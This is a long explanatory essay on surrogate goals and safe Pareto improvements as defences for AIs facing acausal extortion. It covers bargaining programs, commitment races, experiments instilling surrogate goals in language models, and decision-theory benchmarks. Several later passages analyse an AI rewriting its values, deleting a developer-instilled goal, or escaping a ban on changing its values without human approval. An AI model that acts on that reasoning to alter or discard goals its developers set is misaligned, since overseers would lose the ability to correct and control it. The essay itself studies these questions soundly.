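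A program that names more acceptable outcomes can end up with a worse one. In the scheduling example, the third slot gives each principal 1, and the first slot gives the first principal 3. If the first assistant always accepts the third slot, the shared rule may pick it even when the second assistant would have agreed to something the first principal prefers. The programs therefore let each program's set of acceptable outcomes depend on how the other program chooses its set. The first assistant can then accept the third slot only where its principal would otherwise do no better.

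### The limit on losses

With these more flexible programs, DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players can guarantee themselves a payoff called the Pareto meet minimum. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Each player's guaranteed payoff is the lowest one that player gets in any efficient outcome:

(min *u*₁(*a*), min *u*₂(*a*)), where *a* ranges over the efficient outcomes.

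When players are dividing something valuable, a player's worst efficient outcome is usually that the other gets everything. So with the guarantee, neither player does worse than by conceding fully. For example, in *Update for readers*, two nations can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that would cost each of them 50. The guarantee gives each nation at least zero, which is what it would get by giving up the whole territory.

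To secure this, each player adds certain outcomes to the set it will accept. Each added outcome must give both players at least their guaranteed payoff and at least what they would have received from the result the two programs would otherwise have reached. It must also give the other player no more than the larger of these two amounts. If Alice offered Bob more than that, he could remove the outcomes she likes best from his own set, so that the rule would select the more generous one. He gains nothing by removing them as long as her fallback is no better for him than conceding fully.

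The guarantee cannot generally be made stronger, because some beliefs give players no reason to offer anything better. For instance, if Alice thinks Bob may well accept her favorite outcome, she may not want to risk ending up with a compromise.

The running example has two efficient outcomes, no threat and a concession, so the guaranteed payoffs are −10 for the AI and 0 for the extortioner. If the AI refused, the two programs would replace the executed threat with an outcome that gave each side at least its guaranteed payoff. In the worst case, the AI might waste resources worth 10 while the extortioner gave up its threat. An AI that concedes half the time would then lose 10 whether it conceded or refused, twice its average loss with a surrogate goal.

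### A flaw in the argument for the limit

The guarantee also depends on a belief about punishment. Alice must be certain that if she adds her fallback outcomes, Bob will respond only by adding some of them to his own set.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the work, noticed that Bob might have reason to bargain more aggressively. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, the paper's second algorithm, extended in this way, offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same general kind of program, even if they have started to bargain this way. Bob can therefore remove outcomes Alice would have preferred and still fall back on her offer if they fail to agree. He has little to lose by trying, so Alice should not be certain that he won't.

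In a reply under *Update for readers*, one of the researchers accepts that the argument is "pretty questionable" as it stands and outlines a fix in which Alice adds the fallback only if Bob does not punish her for it. The researcher finds the fix promising but is not very confident that it works. The Center says that making the offer conditional appears straightforward but still needs to be formally confirmed.

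The flaw affects the limit on losses. The simpler result, that each player prefers some form of renegotiation, uses the paper's first algorithm, which does not make this unconditional offer.

### Which assumptions distant agents meet

The assumption that agents commit independently requires more than a lack of contact. Being out of contact makes the assumption seem natural, because neither agent can announce a commitment to pressure the other or wait to see what the other does. But according to *Update for readers*, each agent must also either believe that its own commitment is negligible evidence about the other's, or ignore such evidence, as a causal decision theorist would.

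An acausal threat depends on this kind of connection, and an evidential or updateless AI would take it into account. A causal AI could ignore the connection, but it should usually refuse acausal threats anyway, so it has the least need for a guarantee.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not require simultaneous commitments, but it has not checked this carefully. It also speculates that advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment, as well as to the commitment itself. A distant extortioner that models the AI's reasoning could respond this way, and might refuse to take part if it found that the AI had chosen to concede less often because of an SPI.

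The theorem assumes that the players can read each other's programs, but distant agents can only reconstruct each other from general knowledge. It also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and possible strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that they could extend it to players with private information, but in their proposed method the players reveal that information conditionally, which seems hard to do without a way to communicate.

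The assumption about punishment is also doubtful. The Center reports an objection from Finnveden and James Faville that agents may respond to coarse facts about each other, such as whether someone uses SPIs at all. On this view, they fear that responding to finer details would make them exploitable. An agent that declines SPIs might then bargain harder against everyone who uses them. A distant extortioner may know little except coarse facts. If it finds that AIs with surrogate goals concede more often than others, it might demand more from all of them, including the ones that never concede.

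A surrogate goal doesn't require two matching programs, so its incentives are easier to analyze. A researcher replying under *Update for readers* expects that an analogous argument, with different assumptions, would show that an agent has reason to adopt a surrogate goal on its own. But if the AI has to make the surrogate much more attractive to threaten, it would lose bargaining power, as Baumann describes, which could give it a reason not to adopt the goal.

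### The justification gap

Even if everyone would be better off with an SPI than with their default strategies, they might still prefer a third option. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the justification gap and credits Oesterheld with raising it. In his model with Conitzer, an SPI improves on every way the delegates might play the true game, but nothing shows that it also beats strategies outside that default set.

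The AI in the running example could easily face this choice. With a surrogate goal, it loses 5 on average if it concedes half the time. If it refused every threat without a surrogate goal, and extortioners mistakenly expected a concession in only 2 percent of cases, it would lose 2 on average. In that case, the surrogate goal improves on the AI's default, but replacing that default with a policy of refusing every threat is better still.

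One answer is to look for an SPI that improves on any original strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to do this with renegotiation, which can take any ordinary program as its default. If Alice discovers a better program than the one she had in mind, she can make it her default and still renegotiate. Whether this answer holds depends on the assumptions about how the other player will respond.

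Oesterheld's own suggestions include what he calls decision factorization. According to the Center, the agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then decides whether to make other commitments. The AI would no longer have to choose between losing 5 with a surrogate goal and losing 2 without one, because the goal reduces its loss whether it later concedes half the time or refuses every threat. It could therefore adopt the goal before deciding how often to concede.

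This reasoning depends on the AI following the same later policy with or without the surrogate goal. But an AI with the goal may choose a different policy, and extortioners may respond to the difference.

### What else the players might change

Vojtech Kovarik, whom the Center cites on foreknowledge independence, objects that players who know about SPIs will change their other behavior too. In his example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits demand a share of the goods. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, they trample some of the goods. If it resists, both sides suffer injuries and all the goods are lost. Under an SPI, the bandits would come unarmed and the caravan would respond as though they were armed. The merchant's payoff comes first in each cell.

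| Merchant's instruction to the caravan | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan would give in whether or not the bandits are armed, the SPI raises both sides' payoffs from 3 to 4. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits does better by telling the caravan to resist, which gives him 9 and the bandits −1. If he can predict whether the bandits will use the SPI before he gives his instructions, the bandits should decline it. The caravan then gives in to armed bandits, and each side gets 3 instead of 4 because the merchant couldn't be trusted to give the same instructions if the bandits came unarmed.

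Someone might make a delegate more aggressive and hide the change, or gradually come to favor aggressive delegates without noticing. If delegates vary and the more aggressive ones do better, they may also become more common without anyone choosing this. That kind of selection should matter less for a lone AI, which has no rivals, but its developers could still be tempted in the same way as the merchant. If they expect threats against the surrogate goal to be harmless, they have less reason to let the AI concede, and an extortioner that predicts this has less reason to threaten to create spheres instead of suffering.

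Oesterheld replies that he and others who work on SPIs already knew that SPIs require this restraint, and that it is less unrealistic than Kovarik suggests. He agrees that it can be a problem, for example if he plans to hand his resources over to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime because he knows the goal is coming. But an agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions according to the new goals.

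Oesterheld also describes two people who each send a lawyer to negotiate for them. The two clients sign a contract to pay the lawyers only according to the altered payoffs. The lawyers may know that some of the losses they are trying to avoid are harmless to their clients, but they still have reason to avoid them. If a client begs his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer has an incentive to ignore him. The client could instead hire a more aggressive lawyer, though Oesterheld doubts it would be easy to tell how aggressive different lawyers are.

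A lone AI that gives itself a surrogate goal and then decides how often to concede is closest to Oesterheld's favorable case, because its new values give it no extra reason to refuse. Developers who choose both the goal and the AI's willingness to concede are more like clients choosing a lawyer, except that they can test how aggressive their AI is before they use it. An extortioner would need to know which case it faced. If the developers made the AI more stubborn because they were relying on the surrogate goal, the extortioner might do better to ignore that goal.

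## Whether the defense must be in place before the AI reflects

An AI that adopts a surrogate goal makes all its later decisions with that goal, whereas an AI that only plans to adopt one may bargain differently in the meantime. This suggests that the AI should adopt the goal before it reflects on its situation. But reflection could include several activities, and timing matters differently for each.

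While reflecting, the AI might work out which distant agents would threaten it and what they have committed to do. The danger is that it learns of their commitments before making any of its own. It might also settle on a bargaining policy, including how often to concede, and it may choose a different policy if it does not yet have the surrogate goal. Finally, it might think carefully about ethics and come to care more or less about distant suffering. A surrogate goal that matched its old values might then not match the new ones, even if the AI had no wish to remove it.

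### The argument for acting early

The argument for adopting the goal before any modeling or bargaining has four premises:

1. An extortioner can switch to the surrogate only if it works out that the AI will have one before it settles on a threat.
2. An AI that learns of an extortioner's commitment before making any of its own will tend to submit to it.
3. An AI that sets its bargaining policy while expecting to have a surrogate goal will concede less often than one that already has the goal, and extortioners will foresee this.
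4. The AI or its developers may do something in the meantime that rules the goal out.

The first premise follows from how surrogate goals work, since an extortioner cannot respond to something it has not considered. The other premises need more support.

### Learning of a commitment before making one

An AI that is already certain that an extortioner will punish a refusal has reason to concede, as the running example showed.

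In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why one side can do worse by looking at the other first. Alice and Bob each choose a program to make demands for them, and Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before he chooses his own. Looking would help him avoid a clash. But Alice can choose a program that demands more if Bob has looked, because he probably looked in order to adapt to her demands and so will probably give way. Bob must choose between looking, which may get him a worse deal, and choosing blindly, which risks a conflict. He could instead choose a program that lowers its demands whenever the two sides clash, but Alice could demand more from programs of that kind too.

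A distant extortioner could predict whether the AI will study extortioners before deciding how to respond. If the extortioner expects the AI to do so and then take whichever option looks better, it can demand far more. Even if building monuments meant losing 90 instead of 10, the AI would still prefer that to losing 100.

A surrogate goal would also come too late to deflect the threat if the extortioner has already bound itself to create suffering. The AI could start to dislike platinum spheres, but the extortioner's policy doesn't mention spheres, so a refusal would still lead to suffering. However, the extortioner might instead have bound itself to carry out whichever threat it expects to be most effective. It could then still switch to threatening to create a sphere when it works out that the AI will care about one.

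An extortioner may have little reason to close off that possibility. DiGiovanni criticizes the idea that an agent who wants to "move first" in logical time should ignore every offer of an SPI. Bob may do worse if he lets Alice's demands influence his own, but it doesn't follow that responding to any information about her will hurt him, so one would have to explain why this particular information would. An extortioner that learns about a surrogate goal can still demand just as many monuments, so the information seems harmless to the extortioner unless an AI with the goal is also less likely to concede.

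### Who has a stake in the threats

Whether the AI would be less likely to concede may depend on whether it adopts a surrogate goal before or after setting its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent that adopts the goal first cares about the threats it will receive, so it doesn't want to inflate its demands. An agent that sets its demands first lacks this reason for restraint, because it expects the threats to be harmless.

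Suppose one extortioner in five will threaten the AI and follow through no matter how it expects the AI to respond, while the other four threaten only AIs they expect to concede. If the AI always concedes, all five threaten it and it loses 10 each time. If it always refuses, only one in five threatens it. The table shows its average loss per extortioner, assuming every threat is to make a sphere.

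| Policy | Loss to an AI that already has the surrogate goal | Loss by its original values |
|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 10 | 10 |
| Always refuse | 20 | 0 |

An AI that already has the surrogate goal will concede, but one that only expects to have it by the time any threat arrives will refuse. Refusing appears to save the AI 10, but each of the four responsive extortioners then misses out on the 10 it would have received. They could avoid this by deciding, earlier in logical time, to ignore surrogate goals and threaten suffering. If the AI had already decided to refuse and the remaining extortioner also threatened suffering, the AI would lose an average of 20 by its original values, twice what it would have lost by conceding.

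This example is extreme because an AI that always concedes never suffers an executed threat, so the surrogate goal has no harm to prevent. But the incentive is the same for an AI that concedes only sometimes.

Settling a policy first is not always a mistake, because the problem comes from expecting a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI that has never heard of surrogate goals decides to concede to half of all threats of suffering. If it later learns about them and applies the same policy to threats involving spheres, extortioners lose nothing. An AI that expected the goal could try to achieve the same result by bargaining as though extortioners would ignore the goal, as foreknowledge independence requires. The Center thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments, and considers this more likely if foreknowledge independence is necessary.

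### How the option could disappear

The Center also worries about lock-out, in which early AIs or their developers prevent the later use of SPIs. Incentive lock-out happens when agents can still carry out an SPI, but earlier decisions have given one of them a reason not to. For example, it may be harder to persuade the other side to take part when one agent has committed before the other. An agent could then lose its chance to use an SPI just by failing to commit early enough.

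Implementation lock-out happens when an early AI leaves its successors unable to carry out an SPI. In the Center's example, developers worried about misalignment forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have let the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot consult a human. This exception would need careful wording, because an AI might describe other changes to its values as surrogate goals. Still, the Center thinks the exception could add very little risk of misalignment.

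A lone AI has no rivals to fight a war with, but its developers could die out for other reasons or hand over control without ever revisiting a ban on changing its values. The AI could still follow a policy of treating both kinds of threat alike under that ban. Developers would block this policy too if they told the AI never to give anything up to prevent an outcome it doesn't care about. That instruction sounds like common sense, and people who had never thought about surrogate goals could easily include it.

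### Adopting late what one would have chosen early

An updateless AI may be able to wait, because it can do later whatever it would have chosen to do earlier. In one thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks an agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin lands heads, the agent gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even if it has never thought about the game before.

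The same reasoning applies to an AI that has no surrogate goal and infers that an extortioner is threatening to make a sphere. By its original values, it would lose 10 by conceding and nothing by refusing. But before it inferred the threat, it would have preferred a policy of treating sphere threats and threats of suffering alike, since extortioners would otherwise threaten suffering. An updateless AI that concedes to half of all threats of suffering would therefore concede to half of all sphere threats too, without having adopted anything in advance.

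This helps an AI less if it starts with a different decision theory. The Center counts a resolution to make future decisions updatelessly as a commitment, so the AI would still have to make that resolution early enough.

The AI may also not know what it would have chosen earlier, especially if it had not yet heard of surrogate goals. It could imagine its earlier self knowing about them, but it would have to decide what else that earlier self should know. If it adds everything it has since learned, that includes the fact that a particular extortioner is certain to punish refusal, and the AI will submit. If it adds too little, it may follow a policy that is foolish given what it now knows.

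### Extortioners that look ahead

The AI may also be able to wait if extortioners can predict its future. An extortioner that simulates the AI's entire history would see the AI adopt a surrogate goal in its thousandth year, and could decide to threaten a sphere before the AI has thought of one. The delay would not matter as long as the AI was going to adopt the goal whatever the extortioner threatened.

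Other extortioners may not be able to look that far ahead. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), points out that an agent could use so much computing power on a decision that others could no longer simulate it. A young AI is presumably easier to predict than the same AI after it has redesigned itself many times. If so, more extortioners will know about a surrogate goal that the AI adopts early, which is a reason to act early even if there is no race to commit.

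An extortioner that knows little about a particular AI might still expect it to adopt a surrogate goal eventually. The Center expects AIs that are advanced enough to cause catastrophic conflicts to use SPIs by default, though it does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. If most AIs do this, developers may only need to avoid ruling the option out. The Center emphasizes preserving the option more than early adoption, partly because it is a less controversial request, but it acknowledges that AIs left to adopt SPIs on their own might do so too late to prevent some conflicts.

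### What the AI might regret choosing early

The earlier the AI chooses a surrogate, the less it knows about extortioners. Suppose it believes that a sphere would cost an extortioner slightly less than 2 to make, but it actually costs 3. If the AI concedes half the time, a sphere threat is worth 3.5 to the extortioner and a threat of suffering is worth 4, so the extortioner ignores the surrogate and threatens suffering. The AI could have avoided this by learning more about the extortioner's circumstances before choosing.

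However, learning more can weaken the AI's bargaining position. If the AI acts on what it learns, it can respond sensibly to its circumstances, but others can influence it by arranging what it will find. It can prevent this by ignoring what it learns, but then it has to rely on whatever it believed at the start. It cannot escape this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

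An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. But its earlier self had to judge how its responses should depend on facts it did not yet know. Agents with different initial beliefs will make different judgments, and some could end up with incompatible policies. For example, two AIs might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, then fight because they define fairness differently.

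A surrogate goal makes this trade-off less severe because choosing one is not the same as making a demand. To choose a good surrogate, the AI needs to know what extortioners would lose by making spheres or creating suffering. But it may need to avoid learning what particular extortioners have committed to if it is to bargain safely. It could study the resources available in other regions first and commitments later, although the two are hard to separate completely. An agent's circumstances are evidence about what it would commit to, and even general reasoning about incentives might reveal a lot. The AI could avoid this danger by never modeling extortioners, but then it could not tailor its surrogate to them.

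The AI could also adopt a rule early on that it will treat some harmless outcome as seriously as suffering, and choose the outcome later, once it knows more about the resources extortioners would need. Baumann's indirect surrogate goal would allow this, and the AI would already care whether the threats were carried out when it decided how often to concede.

If an AI adopts a surrogate goal early and later revises its values, the goal could make it vulnerable to threats that it could otherwise ignore. Suppose the AI dislikes spheres as much as the suffering in the running example, then decides on reflection to give distant suffering a twentieth of its former weight. It would now count the threatened suffering as a loss of 5, so it would refuse to give up 10 to prevent it. But it would still count a sphere as a loss of 100, so it might concede to a threat to create one.

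The opposite could happen to an AI that starts with purely local values. It would have no use for a surrogate goal until it came to care about distant events. The AI could avoid both problems by tying the strength of its surrogate goal to how much it currently cares about the original goal, instead of keeping it constant. Extortioners would then have to predict how the AI's values will change, but they already need to do that to judge whether a threat of suffering would work.

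### How urgent the race is

The argument for acting early rests partly on the claim that agents must commit quickly. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* initially argued that an agent has plenty of time to think carefully about what to commit to, provided it commits before it learns the other side's commitment by simulating it, and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for others to simulate. If this were right, a lone AI could take its time choosing a surrogate goal, as long as it did not simulate any extortioners.

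The post illustrates this with two agents who each commit to taking a share of a pie without seeing the other's commitment. If both ask for 49 percent, there is no conflict. If both ask for 51 percent, each destroys anything the other takes above the remaining 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The losses are small when the agents misjudge each other slightly, but they grow quickly. By the same rule, two agents who each asked for 60 percent would end up with 20 percent.

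Three days after lowering confidence in the solution to 75 percent, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The argument assumes that an agent should refuse to yield to anyone who commits to an unfair demand. But the agent could make an exception for those who committed before realizing it would make this exception, which would avoid conflicts with them, apparently without encouraging anyone else to make unfair demands. If agents make this exception, those who commit without thinking can win, and the race may return. The author withdrew the claim that agents can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating each other, but still thought that the rule for dividing the pie might stop small disagreements from becoming disasters.

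In the running example, the exception would reduce the AI's loss from each of these extortioners from 100 to 10. Adopting a surrogate goal early helps only against extortioners that check what the AI cares about before they commit, so it might do nothing against these, which commit without thinking.

### Why a delay would not help

Agents who can communicate might make a race less dangerous by agreeing to a delay. Under a protocol called Boomerang, a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent can withdraw it before then. Suppose Alice publishes a commitment to drive straight in a game of Chicken, and Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Because his period ends after hers, the rules let him make his decision depend on hers, so he can prevent a crash by choosing to withdraw if she does not. Each submits a final decision in a scrambled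 form that others can check later but cannot yet read, so neither can pressure the other by revealing it early.

The protocol needs a shared record of who committed when, and enough participants to discourage anyone from committing elsewhere. A lone AI and a distant extortioner have no shared record, and neither could stop the other from committing in some other way.

The AI and the extortioner also could not reproduce the protocol just by predicting each other. In the protocol, Bob can rely on a decision that Alice has actually submitted. The AI would instead have to predict the extortioner's final decision while the extortioner predicted how the AI would respond to that prediction, and each would again have a reason to settle its policy before the other. There may be no single answer to which of them committed first in logical time, so both could claim the advantage of having done so.

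### Three possible orders

Settling on a bargaining policy before adopting a surrogate goal seems a worse mistake than modeling extortioners before adopting one. A surrogate goal adopted late can still deflect threats if extortioners predicted it, or if they know the AI is updateless. But if the AI has become less willing to concede because it expects to have the goal, better prediction makes matters worse by giving extortioners a reason to disregard the goal.

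The table compares three times at which the AI could adopt a surrogate goal. It gives the expected loss from a threat, measured by the AI's original values. Unless stated otherwise, the AI is assumed to concede half the time.

| When the AI adopts the goal | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Before modeling extortioners | Extortioners work out the goal and threaten spheres, and the AI loses 5. | The AI chooses an unsuitable surrogate, so extortioners threaten suffering and it loses 55. |
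| After modeling extortioners, but before settling a bargaining policy | The AI chooses a better surrogate, which extortioners predicted, and loses 5. | Extortioners have already settled on suffering, and the AI loses 55. If it learns of their commitments and always concedes, it loses whatever they demand. |
| After modeling extortioners and settling a bargaining policy | The AI chose its policy without expecting the goal and applies it to spheres too, losing 5. | The AI chose to refuse every threat because it expected the goal to make them harmless. Extortioners carry out threats of suffering, and it loses 100. |

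## Whether a surrogate goal can be instilled and would last

An AI can adopt a surrogate goal at the right time only if somebody knows how to give it one. Developers would have to make the AI take threats against something harmless as seriously as threats against what it really cares about, without otherwise changing its behavior. The AI would then have to keep the goal once it could examine and rewrite its own values.

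### An experiment with burned money

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to instill a surrogate goal in agents built on language models. They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the agent's user, then reviewed each one twice by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money to spread damaging rumors about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, and the agent should ignore that threat.

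In early trials, some models never gave in to threats at all, so they would have treated the two kinds of threat alike without any surrogate goal. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to concede to highly effective threats and ignore harmless ones. They then sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often a model conceded, and compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

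- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat burned money exactly like money spent on harming the user.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it previously answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step program has the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh context.
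- A variant of the three-step program uses a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on 32. In the simplest version, they paired each surrogate threat with the model's own earlier answers to the matching ordinary threat. Those answers discussed rumors or lawsuits and never mentioned burned money, yet the training worked surprisingly well, and better than training on answers from GPT-4, a more capable model.

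### How closely the responses matched

Let *p* be how often a model conceded to an ordinary threat before the change, and *p*′ how often it concedes to the matching surrogate threat afterwards. The main measure is the average of (*p*′ − *p*)² over all scenarios, so zero is a perfect match. Even if a model's true rate of conceding were one half for both threats, sampling 20 answers to each would produce an average squared gap of 0.025 by chance, equivalent to a difference of 16 percentage points. The researchers subtract an estimate of this noise, so some of their estimates are slightly negative.

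Another 1,216 test scenarios gave an agent the chance to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal should not change the agent's behavior in these scenarios, for example by leading it to campaign against art installations in which people burn banknotes.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behavior when there is no threat |
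|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step program | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step program left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them considerably. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because Claude refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step program because it has the fewest side effects. However, GPT-3.5 refused so often to translate threats that the program produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

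These results suggest that developers can get fairly close to concession equivalence. How close they need to get depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the AI in the running example concedes to half of all threats of suffering but only 47 percent of threats to make a sphere. An extortioner then expects 4 from threatening suffering and 3.64 from threatening a sphere, so it threatens suffering and the AI loses 55 on average. If the AI instead concedes to 53 percent of sphere threats, the extortioner threatens to make a sphere and the AI loses only 5.3 on average by its original values. Developers should therefore aim to make the AI slightly too responsive to surrogate threats. They could also offset a shortfall by choosing a sphere that is easier to make, but for a shortfall of 3 percentage points, the extortioner's loss from making it would have to fall from 2 to about 1.3.

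The squared measure does not distinguish between these two errors, and averaging can hide large gaps. A score of 0.001 could mean that the responses differ by about 3 points in every scenario, or by 10 points in a tenth of scenarios and not at all in the rest. An extortioner that knew where the gaps were could threaten the original goal in those cases.

### From stated threats to distant extortioners

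Every threatener in the experiment states its demand and the penalty, and the agent can only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that real targets often have more choices. Someone threatened with negative advertisements might respond with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. An AI facing an acausal threat would first have to work out that an extortioner exists, what it wants, and which outcome it has chosen as the penalty. A mistake about any of these could make the AI respond differently to the two kinds of threat, even if it would treat them identically once it understood them.

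The experiment also had no threateners who could choose their targets. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would test more directly whether threats move to the surrogate.

The three-step program works partly by withholding information from the model that makes the decision, which sees only the translated threat in the third step. The researchers worried that a model that knew it faced a surrogate threat might be less inclined to give in, because it would realize that no real harm could come to the user. An AI that reflects on its own design would discover this arrangement, and one powerful enough to control its region could presumably change it. The experiment used models of the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and gave them no chance to reconsider their goals.

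### How current models reason about predictors and copies

Researchers have begun to test some of the reasoning that acausal threats require. DTBench, from the safety organization Redwood Research, is a set of 537 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, publishes results from it. 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 measure a model's attitudes. An attitude question might ask about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize behind.

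*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions of this kind to measure how similarly two models reason, and reports that telling models about their similarity can lead them to cooperate. One question is about exact copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If models cooperate more with similar agents, they may already be sensitive to the kind of connection that acausal trade and threats depend on. They could also be responding to similarity for other reasons, such as a habit of favoring their own kind.

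Training can change how a model reasons about such connections. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on games between copies made the language model Kimi favor causal decision theory more. The post calls for tests of this effect in more realistic settings. If the effect is general, developers could unintentionally change how an AI responds to acausal threats. An AI that came to reason causally would usually refuse those threats, and would see no point in a surrogate goal meant to deflect them.

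There is less evidence about whether models understand surrogate goals. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives its informal impression that the models it had tried by April 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the center has done some initial work on whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out these improvements, and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about them.

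Even a model that answered every such question correctly might not keep a surrogate goal. It could understand why its developers added it and still conclude that it would be better off without the goal.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky considers an AI that has the right values and also believes that the worst possible event is someone writing a certain string of characters on paper. Extortionists would threaten to write the string instead of threatening anything that people care about. The extra goal would also protect against an error such as a cosmic ray reversing the AI's values, because the reversed AI would fill the universe with harmless pieces of paper.

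He argues that this would not work because the AI's values would not be reflectively consistent, meaning that the AI would not keep them if it could rewrite them. The AI would realize that nobody would ever write the string if the AI didn't care about it. It would therefore have reason to build a successor without the extra goal, to prevent the string from being written.

Baumann, in his Center on Long-Term Risk post, sees two ways an AI might undermine its surrogate goal. It might adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, or remove the first to avoid threats against it. Yudkowsky discusses only removal.

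An extortioner that expects the AI to remove its surrogate goal has no reason to threaten that goal. Suppose making a sphere takes enough resources that the extortioner will threaten to make one only if it is at least 91 percent sure the AI will still care about the sphere when it decides whether to concede. If the AI rewrites itself 100 times before then, and each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of removing the goal, the goal has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving. That is below the threshold, so the extortioner threatens suffering instead, even if it knows which sphere the AI cares about today.

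### A surrogate for the surrogate

An AI that truly dislikes platinum spheres has the same reason to protect itself from sphere threats as it once had to protect itself from threats of suffering. In the running example, it expects to lose 55 by its new values when an extortioner threatens a sphere. If it also came to dislike a certain glass cube, and extortioners threatened the cube instead, it would lose only 5 by the values it had before this second change. The AI would then dislike cubes, and could make the same argument for a third object. Each change looks worth 50 to the AI that makes it, so the argument still applies after every change.

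The first few changes of goal might do little harm. If the AI keeps its earlier goals when it adds a new one, an extortioner that cannot work out the latest object can still threaten to create a sphere, which remains harmless by the AI's original values. If the AI instead replaces the sphere with the cube, an extortioner that loses track of the changes may go back to threatening to cause suffering.

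A long series of surrogates would be more harmful, because each new one has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last. If each object takes 1 percent less to make than the one before, the extortioner's loss from carrying out a threat halves after about 70 changes. The extortioner could then profit from threatening an AI that concedes only one time in ten, which was not worth threatening before.

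A more general surrogate goal might prevent the series from starting. Suppose the AI dislikes anything harmless that an extortioner brings about to carry out a threat, whether it is a sphere, a cube or wasted resources. The AI would then have nothing left to adopt as a second surrogate, because it would already mind an extortioner doing any of these things. This general response rule would also spare extortioners from guessing which object the AI had chosen, but it would not stop the AI from deleting the whole rule.

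### When the AI would gain by deleting the goal

An AI has less reason to delete its surrogate goal than Yudkowsky's example suggests if it dislikes the surrogate no more than the original harm. Suppose the AI dislikes a sphere as much as the suffering in the running example and concedes to half of all threats against either. If it deletes the surrogate goal, it will refuse every sphere threat. The table shows its expected loss, measured by the values it has when it considers deletion.

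| AI's choice | Extortioner threatens a sphere | Extortioner threatens suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the surrogate goal | 55 | 55 |
| Delete the surrogate goal | 100 | 55 |

An extortioner that foresees the deletion will threaten to cause suffering, which the AI minds just as much as it minds a sphere. One that doesn't foresee it will threaten to make a sphere, be refused, and make the sphere. The AI gains nothing in either case, because adding a surrogate goal did not stop it from caring about suffering.

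Yudkowsky's AI differs because it considers the piece of paper the worst possible event. Suppose the AI in the running example counted a sphere as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. If it still conceded half the time, it would expect to lose 505 by keeping the goal and 55 by deleting it, even if extortioners then threatened suffering instead. The risk of an error that reversed its values would give it another reason to delete the goal, since such an error would produce spheres only while it had the goal.

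An AI might also want to delete a surrogate goal that attracts new threats. Suppose the AI concedes one time in ten, and the extortioner would lose 1 by making the sphere. The extortioner doesn't expect to gain from threatening suffering, but does expect to gain from threatening to make the sphere. By its new values, the AI expects to lose 91 from that threat, which it could avoid by deleting the goal. By its original values it expects to lose only 1, but it no longer decides by those values alone.

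How developers compensate a doubtful extortioner therefore affects how long the goal is likely to last. Making the sphere cheaper can bring threats that the AI would not otherwise face. If the AI instead concedes to 60 percent of sphere threats and half of all threats of suffering, it expects to lose 46 by keeping the goal and 55 by deleting it, as long as extortioners would have threatened it anyway. It would then have a reason to keep the goal, but it would hand over monuments more often.

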